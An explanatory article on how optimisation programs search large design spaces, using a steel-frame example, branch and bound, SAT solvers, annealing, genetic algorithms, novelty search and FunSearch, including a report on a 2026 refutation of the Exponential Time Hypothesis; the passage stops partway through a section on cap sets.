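# How machine optimisation searches large design spaces, and where it goes wrong

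## Design spaces, constraints and scores

Machine optimisation is the use of a computer program to find, in a large set of possible designs, one that does well by a measurable score. The program scores one candidate after another and returns the best it has found. Engineers have worked this way for decades. An IBM program of 1963 searched for logic circuits that could recognise printed characters within set limits on the hardware, and structural engineers and chemists now run similar searches for trusses and mixtures of ingredients. A program can try far more candidates than a person could think of, and it will keep an ugly or baffling one if it scores well. But a design can also score well and be useless to the people who asked for it. Both outcomes arise from the same few parts of the problem, and a small engineering example is enough to show them all.

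### A frame with forty possible beams

Suppose a firm wants a steel frame to hold up a water tank. An engineer fixes the positions of the joints, marks which of them rest on the ground and which carry the tank, and draws 40 lines between joints where a beam could go. Every beam has the same thickness. The remaining decision is whether to put a beam on each line. Structural engineers call this drawing a ground structure. *Global optimality in minimum compliance topology optimization of frames and shells* (2020) credits the idea to Dorn and colleagues, who in 1964 replaced a continuous region of possible material with a finite list of possible members. Most of the studies below are about trusses, whose bars only stretch or compress, while a frame's beams also resist bending. The choice of which members to include has the same form in both.

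The **encoding** is the way of writing a design down so that a program can alter it. Here it is a string of 40 bits, one for each possible beam: a 1 in the seventeenth place means that the seventeenth beam is in, and a 0 means that it is out. The **design space** is the set of all candidate designs that the encoding can express. The encoding therefore rules out some designs before any search begins. No string of 40 bits here describes a curved beam, or a joint where the engineer did not put one. *Novelty-Driven Binary Particle Swarm Optimisation for Truss Optimisation Problems* (Assimi, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) uses similar bit strings for several trusses, including one with 25 bars. With a bit for each bar, that truss would have about 33.6 million possible designs. Because the truss is symmetric, the paper assigns one bit to each of eight groups of matching bars, which leaves 256 designs.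 This excludes nearly all the lopsided trusses, regardless of how good they were.

A **constraint** is a condition that a design must meet to be acceptable. For the tank, the engineer might write three: the beams must connect the tank to the ground in a stable way, no beam may carry more stress than the steel allows, and no joint may sink by more than a centimetre when the tank is full. The **feasible region** is the part of the design space that meets every written constraint. An unwritten requirement, even one that everyone at the firm takes for granted, does not exclude any designs from this region.

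The firm's **true aim** is what it wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Presumably it wants a frame that will stand for decades, that welders can build and inspectors can reach, at a price it can afford. No simple program computes all that, so the engineer chooses a **proxy**, a measurable score to optimise in place of the true aim. Suppose the proxy is the total weight of steel, with lighter frames scoring better. Weight is the most common objective in truss problems, and Assimi and colleagues say this is because a light truss saves cost and improves efficiency. Weight therefore stands in for cost, which is only one of the things the firm cares about.

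Substitutions like this are hard to avoid even when the aim seems clear. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, used the example of chess. The "best move" has an exact meaning in principle but is infeasible to compute, so a chess program instead picks the move that maximises an approximate evaluation of the position. Simon pointed out that this move can be very different from the one that wins.

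The **evaluator** is whatever assigns the score. For the frame, it is a structural simulator, a program that calculates the forces in the beams, checks them against the constraints and adds up the weight. In other problems it may be a physical test, a human judge or a **surrogate model**, which is a learned predictor that stands in for a test too slow or expensive to run every time. Duong, Vo and Nanakorn (2026), in *Statistical Firefly Algorithm for Truss Topology Optimization*, used a simple scoring rule. A truss that meets the constraints is scored by its weight, and one that breaks any of them receives 10^20, which is so large that every feasible truss scores better.

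### Any feasible design, or the best one

Finding some design that meets the constraints is a different task from finding the one with the best score, and often a much easier one. For the tank frame the easy task may be trivial: put in all 40 beams. The result is heavy, but it probably stands. (It need not be so easy. Constraints can conflict, and then most of the work may go into finding any feasible design at all.)

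Results from Duong and colleagues give some idea of the gap. One of their problems is close in size to the tank frame, with 39 possible bars between 12 joints, though there the program also chose the thickness of each bar. They ran an ordinary firefly algorithm on it 1,000 times. In this kind of search, a population of candidates moves towards its better-scoring members. They report that the population reaches the feasible region within the first few of each run's 1,000 rounds. The lightest truss found in the study keeps 15 of the 39 bars and weighs 193.2 pounds. Only 21.5 per cent of the runs ended within 2 per cent of that weight. The average run ended at 216.0 pounds and the worst at 304.6.

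The highest stress in the winning truss is 20,000 pounds per square inch, which is also the limit set by the constraint. This is to be expected, since extra strength takes more steel, which worsens the score. A cautious designer might stop well short of the limit out of habit, so the exact wording of a constraint matters more when an optimiser does the design. An engineer who wants a safety margin has to include it in the stress limit.

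### Counting the designs

Checking every frame is the only simple method that is sure to find the best one. Each additional possible beam doubles the number of designs, because every existing design can either include it or leave it out. Forty possible beams therefore give 2^40 designs, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million designs per second, checking them all would take about 13 days, but with sixty possible beams it would take about 36,500 years.

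A million checks a second is a generous assumption for structures. In the 39-bar problem, Duong and colleagues averaged 189,822 evaluations in 32.9 seconds, or roughly 5,800 a second. At that rate, checking the designs for the 40-beam frame would take years.

| Possible beams | Designs | Time at 1,000,000 checks a second | Time at 5,800 checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second | 3 minutes |
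| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 6 years |
| 60 | about 1.15 quintillion | 36,500 years | 6.3 million years |

A computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more beams. Assimi and colleagues checked every bit string for trusses that needed at most 12 bits (4,096 designs), and used other methods for longer strings. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a paper on a software platform for developing chemicals and materials, considers recipes in which each ingredient is optional. A complete list of these recipes also soon becomes too long to store and score.

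Some methods avoid checking every design by ruling out whole groups at once, and others do so by trial, selection and revision. Any method that visits only a small part of the space has to visit some parts first. **Search bias** is any feature of a search that makes it reach some designs sooner or more often than others. For example, a program that starts from the full 40-beam frame and removes one beam at a time will try many heavy frames before it reaches a light one.

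### Search pressure

It is useful to have a number for how strongly a search has selected for score. Take the design that the search returned, and ask what fraction *p* of candidates drawn at random would score at least as well. The **search pressure**, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction:

search pressure = log₂(1/*p*)

If only one random candidate in a million would match or beat a design, the design represents about 20 bits of optimisation pressure, since 2^20 is a little over a million. Each further bit makes the design twice as rare. Yudkowsky (2008) defined the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* for any process that steers outcomes according to a preference ranking. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates it with a small example. If a process reaches the second best of eight outcomes, the fraction of outcomes at least as good, *p*, is two in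 eight, or a quarter, so the pressure is 2 bits.

The scale for the tank frame stops at 40 bits, which is the pressure represented by the lightest feasible frame if no other ties with it. Blind sampling climbs the scale slowly because each extra bit doubles the number of draws needed. The best of a thousand random frames typically represents about 10 bits, and the best of a million about 20.

The same scale quantifies the earlier distinction between feasible and best. One truss in the study by Assimi and colleagues has 4,096 possible layouts, of which 1,900 pass the preliminary tests of feasibility. If every layout that fails is ranked below every layout that passes, merely passing represents 1.1 bits, about what two random draws would give, while the single best layout represents 12 bits.

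The measure has limits. It depends on how one draws the random candidates. If the draws come only from the 1,900 layouts that pass, the best of them represents 10.9 bits instead of 12. It also uses only the order of the scores, so a frame lighter than its nearest rival by a gram counts the same as one lighter by a tonne. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that accounts for the size of the difference but doesn't find a satisfactory one. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay correctly objected that the formula leaves out the number of trials, which is a reason to treat the figure as a description of the result and not of the work behind it. Finally, the measure captures rarity only by score, so a frame that is one in a trillion by weight may be ordinary, or worse, by the firm's true aim.

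### Written and unwritten requirements

An ordinary search program is bound only by the requirements someone has written down, whereas a person designing a frame also applies unwritten ones. This difference explains most of the peculiarities of machine optimisation, good and bad.

Simon described how a human architect works out what a design problem requires while solving it. The architect starts with little more than a budget and the size of the family or the number of rooms. Thinking about the heating reminds the architect that the house should stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside, and then that it matters how much heat the walls let through. At the start there is no definite test that a finished house must pass, and the architect assembles one along the way. A problem fit for a program, by contrast, needs a definite test from the outset and a mechanical way of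 applying it.

The architect's memory is limited. Some criteria, as Simon says, never come to mind, and the architect forgets others when turning to a different part of the house. Frank Lloyd Wright presumably meant his roofs to keep water out, but they often leaked. Simon also denied that the difference is one between people and machines as such. A program with a large store of knowledge, and a way to recognise when a piece of it becomes relevant, could add requirements to its own problem much as the architect does. The searches described so far have no such store, only a bit string, a list of constraints and a score.

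Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997), in *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, gave an optimiser six joints, two of them fixed, and one set of forces that the truss had to carry. The optimiser had to distribute a fixed amount of material among the possible bars to make the truss as stiff as possible under those forces. It found the stiffest truss, but that truss is completely unstable. One of its bars can swing freely about a joint, so even a tiny push from a direction not on the list makes the truss give way. An engineer would know without being told that a structure must also withstand other forces, such as wind, but the optimiser's only requirement was stiffness under the listed forces. A candidate that scores well but fails the true aim is an **exploit**; the literature also uses the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming".

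In a second set of trials, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski measured the damage on small pyramids with three, four and five sides, which had to resist a twisting load at the top. This time the optimiser left bars around the top, but they were extremely thin. Unlisted forces only a tenth as large as the listed load made the worst-case flexibility 7.5, 12.2 and 2.7 times as great, respectively. They then reran the optimisation with unlisted forces of up to 30 per cent of the listed load included in the problem. The new pyramids had bars in the same places, but the top ones contained about 80 times as much material. In the three-sided pyramid, this was still only 0.1 per cent of the total. Under the original load, the new pyramids were less than 0.3 per cent more flexible than the old ones.

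Writing down the missing requirement can sacrifice more performance than this. When the twisting forces acted one at a time instead of together, the same protection made the pyramids 9, 29 and 56 per cent more flexible under the listed loads, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found it difficult to say which of the two designs was better.

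## Searching every possibility

An exact search guarantees that no candidate in the design space scores better than the one it returns. The simplest kind, enumeration, tries every candidate. A program can decide one variable at a time and try both values of each, as in Dalhousie University's textbook page *Satisfiability*. With n variables, the choices form a tree with n levels and 2^n leaves, one for each candidate. Better exact methods explore the same kind of tree but cut off a branch once they can prove it contains nothing better than the best candidate found so far.

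### Branch and bound

Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published **branch and bound** in 1960 for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The method needs a good candidate to start from and a quick way to compute a limit that no candidate in a branch can exceed.

Suppose the task is to pack the greatest total value into a bag with a weight limit of 10, choosing from four items: A (value 10, weight 5), B (value 40, weight 4), C (value 30, weight 6) and D (value 50, weight 3). Each item is in or out, so there are 16 subsets, some too heavy. A greedy packer takes items in order of value per unit of weight, which here is D, B, C, A. D and B together weigh 7. Neither C nor A fits in the remaining 3, so the greedy packing is worth 90.

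To check whether another packing could beat 90, the program calculates a limit on the value of a whole group of packings by allowing items to be cut. The best packing is then easy to find, because the program can add items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, and cut the last one to fit. The value of that packing is the limit. Cutting is optional, so no packing of whole items in the group can be worth more.

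| Node | Decisions so far | Best packing if cutting is allowed | Bound | Subsets covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | D, B, half of C | 105 | 16 | split on C |
| 2 | C in | C, D, a quarter of B | 90 | 8 | discard |
| 3 | C out | D, B, three fifths of A | 96 | 8 | split on A |
| 4 | C out, A in | A, D, half of B | 80 | 4 | discard |
| 5 | C out, A out | D, B | 90 | 4 | best is 90 |

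The program discards node 2 because no subset in it can be worth more than the 90 already found. At node 5, both remaining items fit whole, so the bound is the value of an actual packing. Nodes 2, 4 and 5 cover 8, 4 and 4 subsets, which accounts for all 16.

The greedy packing was already the best one, and searching the five nodes only confirmed that. On large problems too, a solver may often find the best design early and spend most of its time ruling out the rest. How long that takes depends on how tight the bounds are. The best real packing with C in it is worth 80, and the bound for that branch was 90. If the bound had been 91, the program would have had to search the branch. With loose enough bounds, branch and bound visits nearly as many candidates as plain enumeration.

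### Satisfiability and learned conflicts

A satisfiability (SAT) problem is to decide whether any assignment of values to a set of true-or-false variables satisfies every **clause** in a list. Each clause requires at least one of several conditions to hold, such as "beam 2 is out or beam 4 is in". Optimisation can be treated as a series of these yes-or-no questions. For example, the first might be whether any acceptable frame weighs under 900 kilograms, and the second whether any weighs under 850. If the answers are yes and then no, the frame that answers the first question is within 50 kilograms of the lightest possible.

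Modern SAT solvers gain much of their speed by learning from dead ends. Suppose two rules apply to the tank frame. The first is that if beams 2 and 3 are both in, beam 4 must be in as well. The second is that beams 2, 3 and 4 must not all be in, because together they would block a hatch. When the solver tries beams 1, 2 and 3, the first rule requires beam 4 and the second forbids it.

A plain search would back up, remove beam 3 and continue, then hit the same conflict later when it tried beams 2 and 3 without beam 1. A conflict-learning solver traces the conflict to its causes. Beam 1 wasn't one of them, so the solver adds a clause requiring at least one of beams 2 and 3 to be left out. That clause excludes a quarter of all possible frames, about 275 billion designs, from the rest of the search. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah built this technique into their solver GRASP in 1996.

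According to lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, solvers often handle SAT problems very efficiently but still take exponential time on some real instances.

### Short programs, long endgames and a colouring problem

Exact searches have produced some strange designs. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) searched for the shortest machine-code program that computes a given function. It tried every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on, usually with a chosen subset of the processor's instructions. To go fast enough, it ran each candidate on a few test inputs and rejected any that gave a wrong answer.

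One target was the sign function, which returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. A standard compiler produced nine instructions for it. Massalin thought that a clever programmer could manage six, using comparisons and jumps. The superoptimiser found four, with no comparison or jump among them. They rely on the carry bit, a one-bit flag in which the processor records overflow from arithmetic:

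1. Double the input. This pushes its sign into the carry bit, which becomes 1 if the input was negative.
2. Subtract a second register from itself, and subtract the carry bit too. The register now holds −1 for a negative input and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled input, again subtracting the carry bit. This leaves the carry bit at 1 unless the input was zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry bit. The result is −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative input, 0 for zero, and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive input.

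Each step is ordinary arithmetic, but hardly anyone would think of a sign test this way.

Chess endgame tables come from an exact search that runs backwards from checkmate. The program lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates. It then marks each position from which the winning side can move to a marked one, and each position in which every move by the losing side leads to a marked one. It repeats this until no new marks appear. The unmarked positions are draws. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, reported a win with rook and knight against two knights that takes 243 moves to reach a decisive capture. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner. Researchers at Moscow State University completed tables for seven pieces in 2012, in which the longest forced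 mate takes 549 moves.

The third result is a theorem about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for determining whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, gave each number a variable and each triple two clauses, one requiring a red member and the other a blue one. They found that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

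The number of ways to colour 7,825 numbers has 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues split the problem into about a million parts and ran conflict-learning solvers on them for about two days, using 800 processor cores. The resulting proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and a separate program confirmed it. The proof is too long for anyone to read, and it gives no insight into why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at another number.

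### What the guarantee covers

In an exact search, assumptions about where good designs are likely to be, known as search bias, affect how long the search takes but not the score of the final answer. If several designs tie for the best score, the order of the search may decide which one the program returns. The result still depends on people's assumptions in the encoding, the constraints and the score, and the design is guaranteed to be the best only under those assumptions.

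Massalin's search, for instance, showed that no shorter program could be built from the instructions it was allowed to use. An excluded instruction might have permitted a shorter one. The search also ranked programs by length, and the shortest program may not be the fastest. Showing that the winning program was correct took a separate argument, such as the one in the four steps above, because passing a few test inputs doesn't prove that a program works for all of them.

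The 243-move chess win holds only without the fifty-move rule, which the table left out. Under this tournament rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. This ending has no pawns, so the defender could claim the draw long before the decisive capture.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's unstable truss was also the stiffest possible under the forces on their list, so searching harder could not have helped. An exact search applies the greatest search pressure that a design space allows (4 bits for the knapsack, where one subset in 16 is best), so if the highest-scoring candidate is an exploit, the search will return it. This problem largely doesn't arise for the colouring theorem, because its clauses state the mathematical question itself, with no wider aim behind them.

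An exhaustive search can also be very narrow. In *RadonBench*, Xu, De Loera and colleagues (2026) looked for 11 points on a three-dimensional grid such that, however one splits them into two groups, the smallest convex shapes around the groups share no grid point. Their exhaustive method took 50 fixed sets of 10 points and tried every position for an eleventh in a box of 20 by 20 by 8. Its best set still had two grid points that were shared under some split. A simple local search, which offers no guarantee but could move any of the points, found a set with only one. Xu and colleagues stress that these failures don't show that no such set exists.

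### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three conditions, is the standard test of how much faster than enumeration an exact search can be in the worst case. The colouring problem above is an example of 3-SAT. Enumeration takes about 2^n steps for n variables. For decades, better algorithms only reduced the base of that exponential. As of August 2026, the record was about 1.307^n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems.

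In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this progress must eventually stop. Their **Exponential Time Hypothesis** (ETH) is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers have relied on it in hundreds of studies, many of which use it to argue that other problems are hard too.

The hypothesis is false. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each produced an algorithm that disproves it. OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October 2026, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports, and the company announced it on 26 October, the date on Anthropic's paper. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time that both algorithms achieve:

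2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The O notation omits a constant factor. In the exponent, n now has a multiplier, log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any positive constant c the new algorithms eventually need fewer than 2^(cn) steps. But the multiplier shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the omitted constant ignored, it is 1 at 65,536 variables, a half at 2^256 variables and a sixteenth at 2^65,536.

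Both algorithms count all the satisfying assignments, which is more than the yes-or-no question requires. OpenAI's version uses no randomness and only a polynomial amount of memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Anthropic's algorithm, according to Majdoddin's *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), turns the count into a sum over a network in which every node connects to every other. It rewrites that sum as a combination of simpler sums, some added and some subtracted, then merges groups of nodes and repeats. Each level of this recursion squares the number of nodes and cuts the exponent per bit of the network by a factor of about √2. Starting from two nodes, t levels give 2^(2^t) nodes and cut the exponent by a factor of √(2^t), which is the square root of the logarithm of the number of nodes. This produces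 the √(log n) in the running time.

Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI also published a proof with a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The strong form of the hypothesis, which held that the best possible base gets arbitrarily close to 2 as clauses get longer, is also false. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

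The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it remains open whether P equals NP, that is, whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose running time is only a polynomial in n. Brunner and colleagues derive slightly weaker forms of many of the old hardness results from a 1990 conjecture, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of n below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithms are consistent with that conjecture. For example, ETH had ruled out running times substantially below 2^(√n) for finding a round trip through every point of a planar network. The 1990 conjecture rules out 2^(n^0.49), or any other fixed power of n below one half in the exponent.

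*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several other problems that get the same speed-up, including finding a large set of network nodes with no two directly linked. The paper finds no way to extend the speed-up to problems whose solution must form one connected piece. A natural way of writing connectedness as clauses needs about n log n variables, and at that size the new bound is no longer below exponential in n. Many designs must be connected, including the tank frame.

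### Practical solving after the refutation

The new algorithms have not changed how anyone solves real SAT problems, and neither laboratory intended its algorithm for practical use. Majdoddin calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than the best earlier methods. For general 3-SAT, the estimate was about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables, which Majdoddin's improvements lowered to about 2^(8.6 billion). By comparison, the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Formulas with as many clauses as variables are easier, but the improved figure for them is still about 2^420 clauses. OpenAI's main algorithm is just exhaustive search for formulas with fewer than about 2^(10.9 billion) variables.

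Majdoddin also showed that no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan as Anthropic's can gain an advantage on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. A usable method would therefore need a different construction, not just better constants.

Impagliazzo told AFP that he expected no immediate consequences for almost all people (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT who had long doubted the hypothesis, called the refutation "still a theoretical result" but thought it could make computing much more efficient in many settings. For now, engineers with hard design problems still depend on tight bounds and learned conflicts.

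## Searching by trial, selection and revision

When a design space is too large to cover and no one can compute tight bounds for it, engineers usually give up the guarantee of finding the best design. They score a small sample of designs and use the scores to decide what to try next. The simplest method is **hill climbing**. The program starts with one design, tries small changes, and keeps a change if it improves the score. It stops when no small change helps. It has then reached a **local optimum**, a design that scores at least as well as all its neighbours but may be much worse than the best design.

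The packing problem from the previous section has several local optima. The items are A (value 10, weight 5), B (value 40, weight 4), C (value 30, weight 6) and D (value 50, weight 3). The weight limit is 10, and the best packing is B and D, worth 90. Suppose a hill climber can add or remove one item at a time and starts with A alone. Its best change is to add D, for a total value of 60. It is then stuck, because removing either item lowers the value and adding B or C breaks the weight limit. Five pairs of items fit within the limit and all five are local optima, so the climber can stop at any of four pairs worth less than B and D.

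Whether a design is a trap depends on which changes the program can make. If the program could also swap one item for another, it would replace A with B and reach 90 in one step, and the other three traps would disappear too. The choice of moves is therefore a search bias. In larger problems, nobody can tell in advance which moves will remove the traps.

### Simulated annealing

Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues described **simulated annealing** in 1983. It escapes some local optima by occasionally accepting a change for the worse. At each step the program makes a random change. If the score doesn't fall, the program keeps the change. If the score falls, the program keeps the change with probability

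exp(−loss / temperature)

The loss is the drop in score. The temperature is a number that the program gradually lowers during the search. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets atoms settle into a stable arrangement.

A search stuck with A and D has to remove A, losing 10, before it can add B. If it is stuck with C and D (worth 80), it has to remove C first, losing 30.

| Temperature | Chance of accepting a loss of 10 | Chance of accepting a loss of 30 |
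|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 55% |
| 10 | 37% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.00003% |

At a high temperature the search moves almost at random, and near zero it is ordinary hill climbing. If the temperature falls too fast, the search gets trapped, as hill climbing can. Mathematicians have proved that sufficiently slow cooling finds the best design with probability approaching 1, but a schedule that slow can take longer than checking every design.

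### Genetic algorithms

A **genetic algorithm** works on a population of designs and builds new ones from parts of the old. Each round is called a generation. For the packing problem, a generation might go as follows.

1. **Initial population.** The program writes each packing as four bits, one each for A, B, C and D, so that 1001 means A and D. It draws four at random: 0110, 1001, 0100 and 1000.
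2. **Scoring.** The packings are worth 70, 60, 40 and 10. A packing over the weight limit would score 0.
3. **Selection.** Better designs are more likely to become parents. Here the program picks the top two, 0110 and 1001.
4. **Crossover.** The program cuts both parents at a random place and exchanges the ends. A cut after the second bit gives 0101 and 1010.
5. **Mutation.** Each bit of each child has a small chance of flipping. Suppose the first bit of 1010 flips, which gives 0010.
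6. **Replacement.** The program scores the children and keeps the best four of the six designs. The first child, B and D, is worth 90. The second, C alone, is worth 30 and drops out along with 1000.

The average value of the population has risen from 45 to 65. Both parents were local optima for the hill climber, but crossover produced the best packing from them in one step. This was lucky, since a cut after the first or third bit would have given no child worth more than 50. Large populations and many generations make such luck more likely. Crossover also depends on the encoding. It works best when a good part of one design is still good inside another, and when the bits for that part are close enough together that the cut doesn't separate them.

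A genetic algorithm can get stuck too. High-scoring designs leave more descendants, and after enough generations the whole population may be nearly identical. Crossover between identical strings produces nothing new, so new designs can then come only from mutation. Common remedies are to select less strictly or to run several separate populations, called islands, that occasionally exchange designs.

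### Topology optimisation

Annealing and genetic algorithms need only scores from the evaluator. If the evaluator can also calculate how a tiny change to each part of the design would affect the score, a search can improve all the parts at once. **Topology optimisation** does this to distribute a limited amount of material through a block so that the structure is as stiff as possible.

In the usual version, the program divides the block into thousands of small cells and gives each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The engineer specifies the supports, the loads and the share of the block that may be filled. If that share is 40 per cent, every cell starts at a density of 0.4. In each round, a simulator calculates how the block bends under the loads. From that one simulation, the program works out how much stiffness a little more material in each cell would add. It then moves material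 from the cells where it adds least stiffness to those where it adds most. Over many rounds, this produces struts and holes that the engineer did not specify.

Half-dense material is usually impossible to make, so the program penalises it. A common rule is to multiply a cell's stiffness by the cube of its density. A half-dense cell then uses half the material but provides only an eighth of the stiffness, which pushes cells towards solid or empty. (Raw results can also contain checkerboard patterns, which come from errors in the simulation.)

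The penalty creates local optima. Suppose two struts stand side by side under a load and share one unit of material, and the second is made of slightly better steel. If x₁ and x₂ are their densities, the total stiffness is

x₁³ + 1.2x₂³

The best design puts all the material into the second strut, for a stiffness of 1.2. A search that starts from an even split will find it. But if the search starts with 0.6 in the first strut and 0.4 in the second, extra material adds stiffness at a rate of 1.08 in the first strut and only 0.58 in the second, so the program moves everything into the first strut and stops at a stiffness of 1. Without the cubic penalty, it would have chosen the second strut from any starting point. Engineers therefore often begin with no penalty and increase it gradually, which tends to help but doesn't guarantee the best design.

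### Rewarding what is new

Sometimes following the score takes the search in the wrong direction almost from the start. In a woven finger trap, for example, pulling the fingers apart seems like progress, but they come free only if one first pushes them together. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive and propose to stop rewarding progress altogether. Their **novelty search** is a genetic algorithm that selects designs for behaving differently from earlier ones.

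The user first decides how to describe behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. The novelty of a design x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours μ₁, ..., μₖ:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + ... + dist(x, μₖ)]

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. The archive makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already found.

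Lehman and Stanley compared three versions of a search that evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. The robot had six distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the goal. One version rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, another rewarded them for finishing where few had finished before, and a third selected them at random. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot could earn a high score for closeness by driving into one.

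| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not run |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, and the search that rewarded closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than selecting at random. To finish close to the goal by the true route, a robot must first pass through places that score much worse than the dead ends. Novelty search did not use that score, so low scores did not steer it away from those places.

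In the last row of the table, the maze is missing two outer walls, so a robot could drive off into open space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. The walls had limited the number of new behaviours. Lehman and Stanley also described behaviour by the robot's final position, which is the feature that matters for reaching a goal. Novelty search therefore depends on human assumptions, though different ones from a search that rewards progress. The hard maze was built to be deceptive, so 39 against 3 is not a typical margin. In a second task, however, controllers from novelty search also made a simulated two-legged robot walk further.

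*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents **MAP-Elites**, which uses the score again but only compares designs with similar features. The user chooses a few features that can vary between designs and divides their ranges into a grid. For the tank frame, the features might be the number of beams and the height of the frame's centre of gravity. Each square holds the best design found so far with those features. The program picks a stored design, changes it at random, and calculates the new design's score and features. The new design goes into the square for its features if that square is empty or if it has a better score than the design already there.

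A light frame with 15 beams therefore can't displace a heavier one with 25, and the 25-beam frame stays available as a starting point for something better. This makes the whole search less likely to settle on one local optimum, though each square can still hold a mediocre design. The user gets a map of what is possible instead of a single design. Mouret and Clune cite a study in which such a map provided alternatives when an original behaviour stopped working. They called their own experimental data preliminary, but many later systems have adopted the method.

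### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Genetic algorithms can also evolve computer programs, but random changes to code usually break it, and designing better mutations by hand takes knowledge of the problem. A language model trained on a lot of human-written code can propose changes that usually run and sometimes help. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that combines such a model with an automatic evaluator.

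Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are built from lists of n digits where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits add up to a multiple of 3. For example, 00, 11 and 22 form a line. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions (n = 2), the largest has four lists, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 lists, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space at around 3^1,600.

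FunSearch searches for large cap sets by evolving only a **priority function**, a short piece of code that gives each list a number. A fixed program, written by the researchers, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the list with the highest priority, skipping any list that would complete a line. At the start, the function gave every list the same priority. If the fixed program breaks ties in numerical order, it then selects all the lists made of 0s and 1s, which in eight dimensions form a cap set of 2^8 = 256 lists. A better priority function changes the order in which lists are added, which leaves room for more of them.

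The search then repeats a loop.

1. The program picks two priority functions from its database, favouring those with high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a new function with no code under it.
3. The language model writes the missing code.
4. The evaluator runs the new function and measures the resulting cap set. It discards code that fails, takes too long or gives an invalid set.
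5. Functions that pass go into the database with their scores.

In the first step, the program chooses functions by a rule much like the one in annealing. It groups functions with identical scores and selects a group with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). The database is divided into separate islands. Every four hours the program empties the worse half of them and restarts each with a copy of the best function from a surviving island. This is likely to replace a run stuck at a local optimum with a more promising one.

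FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Experiments typically used about a million samples from the language model, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. Anyone can verify the result by using a computer to check that the set contains no line. The winning function gave weight to whether the same digit appeared in matching positions counted from the two ends of a list. The researchers used this clue about the set's structure to simplify the code by hand into an explicit description of the set.

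### The symmetry in the evolved code

Reading the code was more useful in a related problem, which is to find how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions n increases. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has c points, the capacity is the highest value that c^(1/n) reaches or approaches as n varies. The 512-point set in eight dimensions gives 512^(1/8), about 2.181, which is below the lower bound of 2.2180 that other researchers had already proved. Their method used **admissible sets**, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones.

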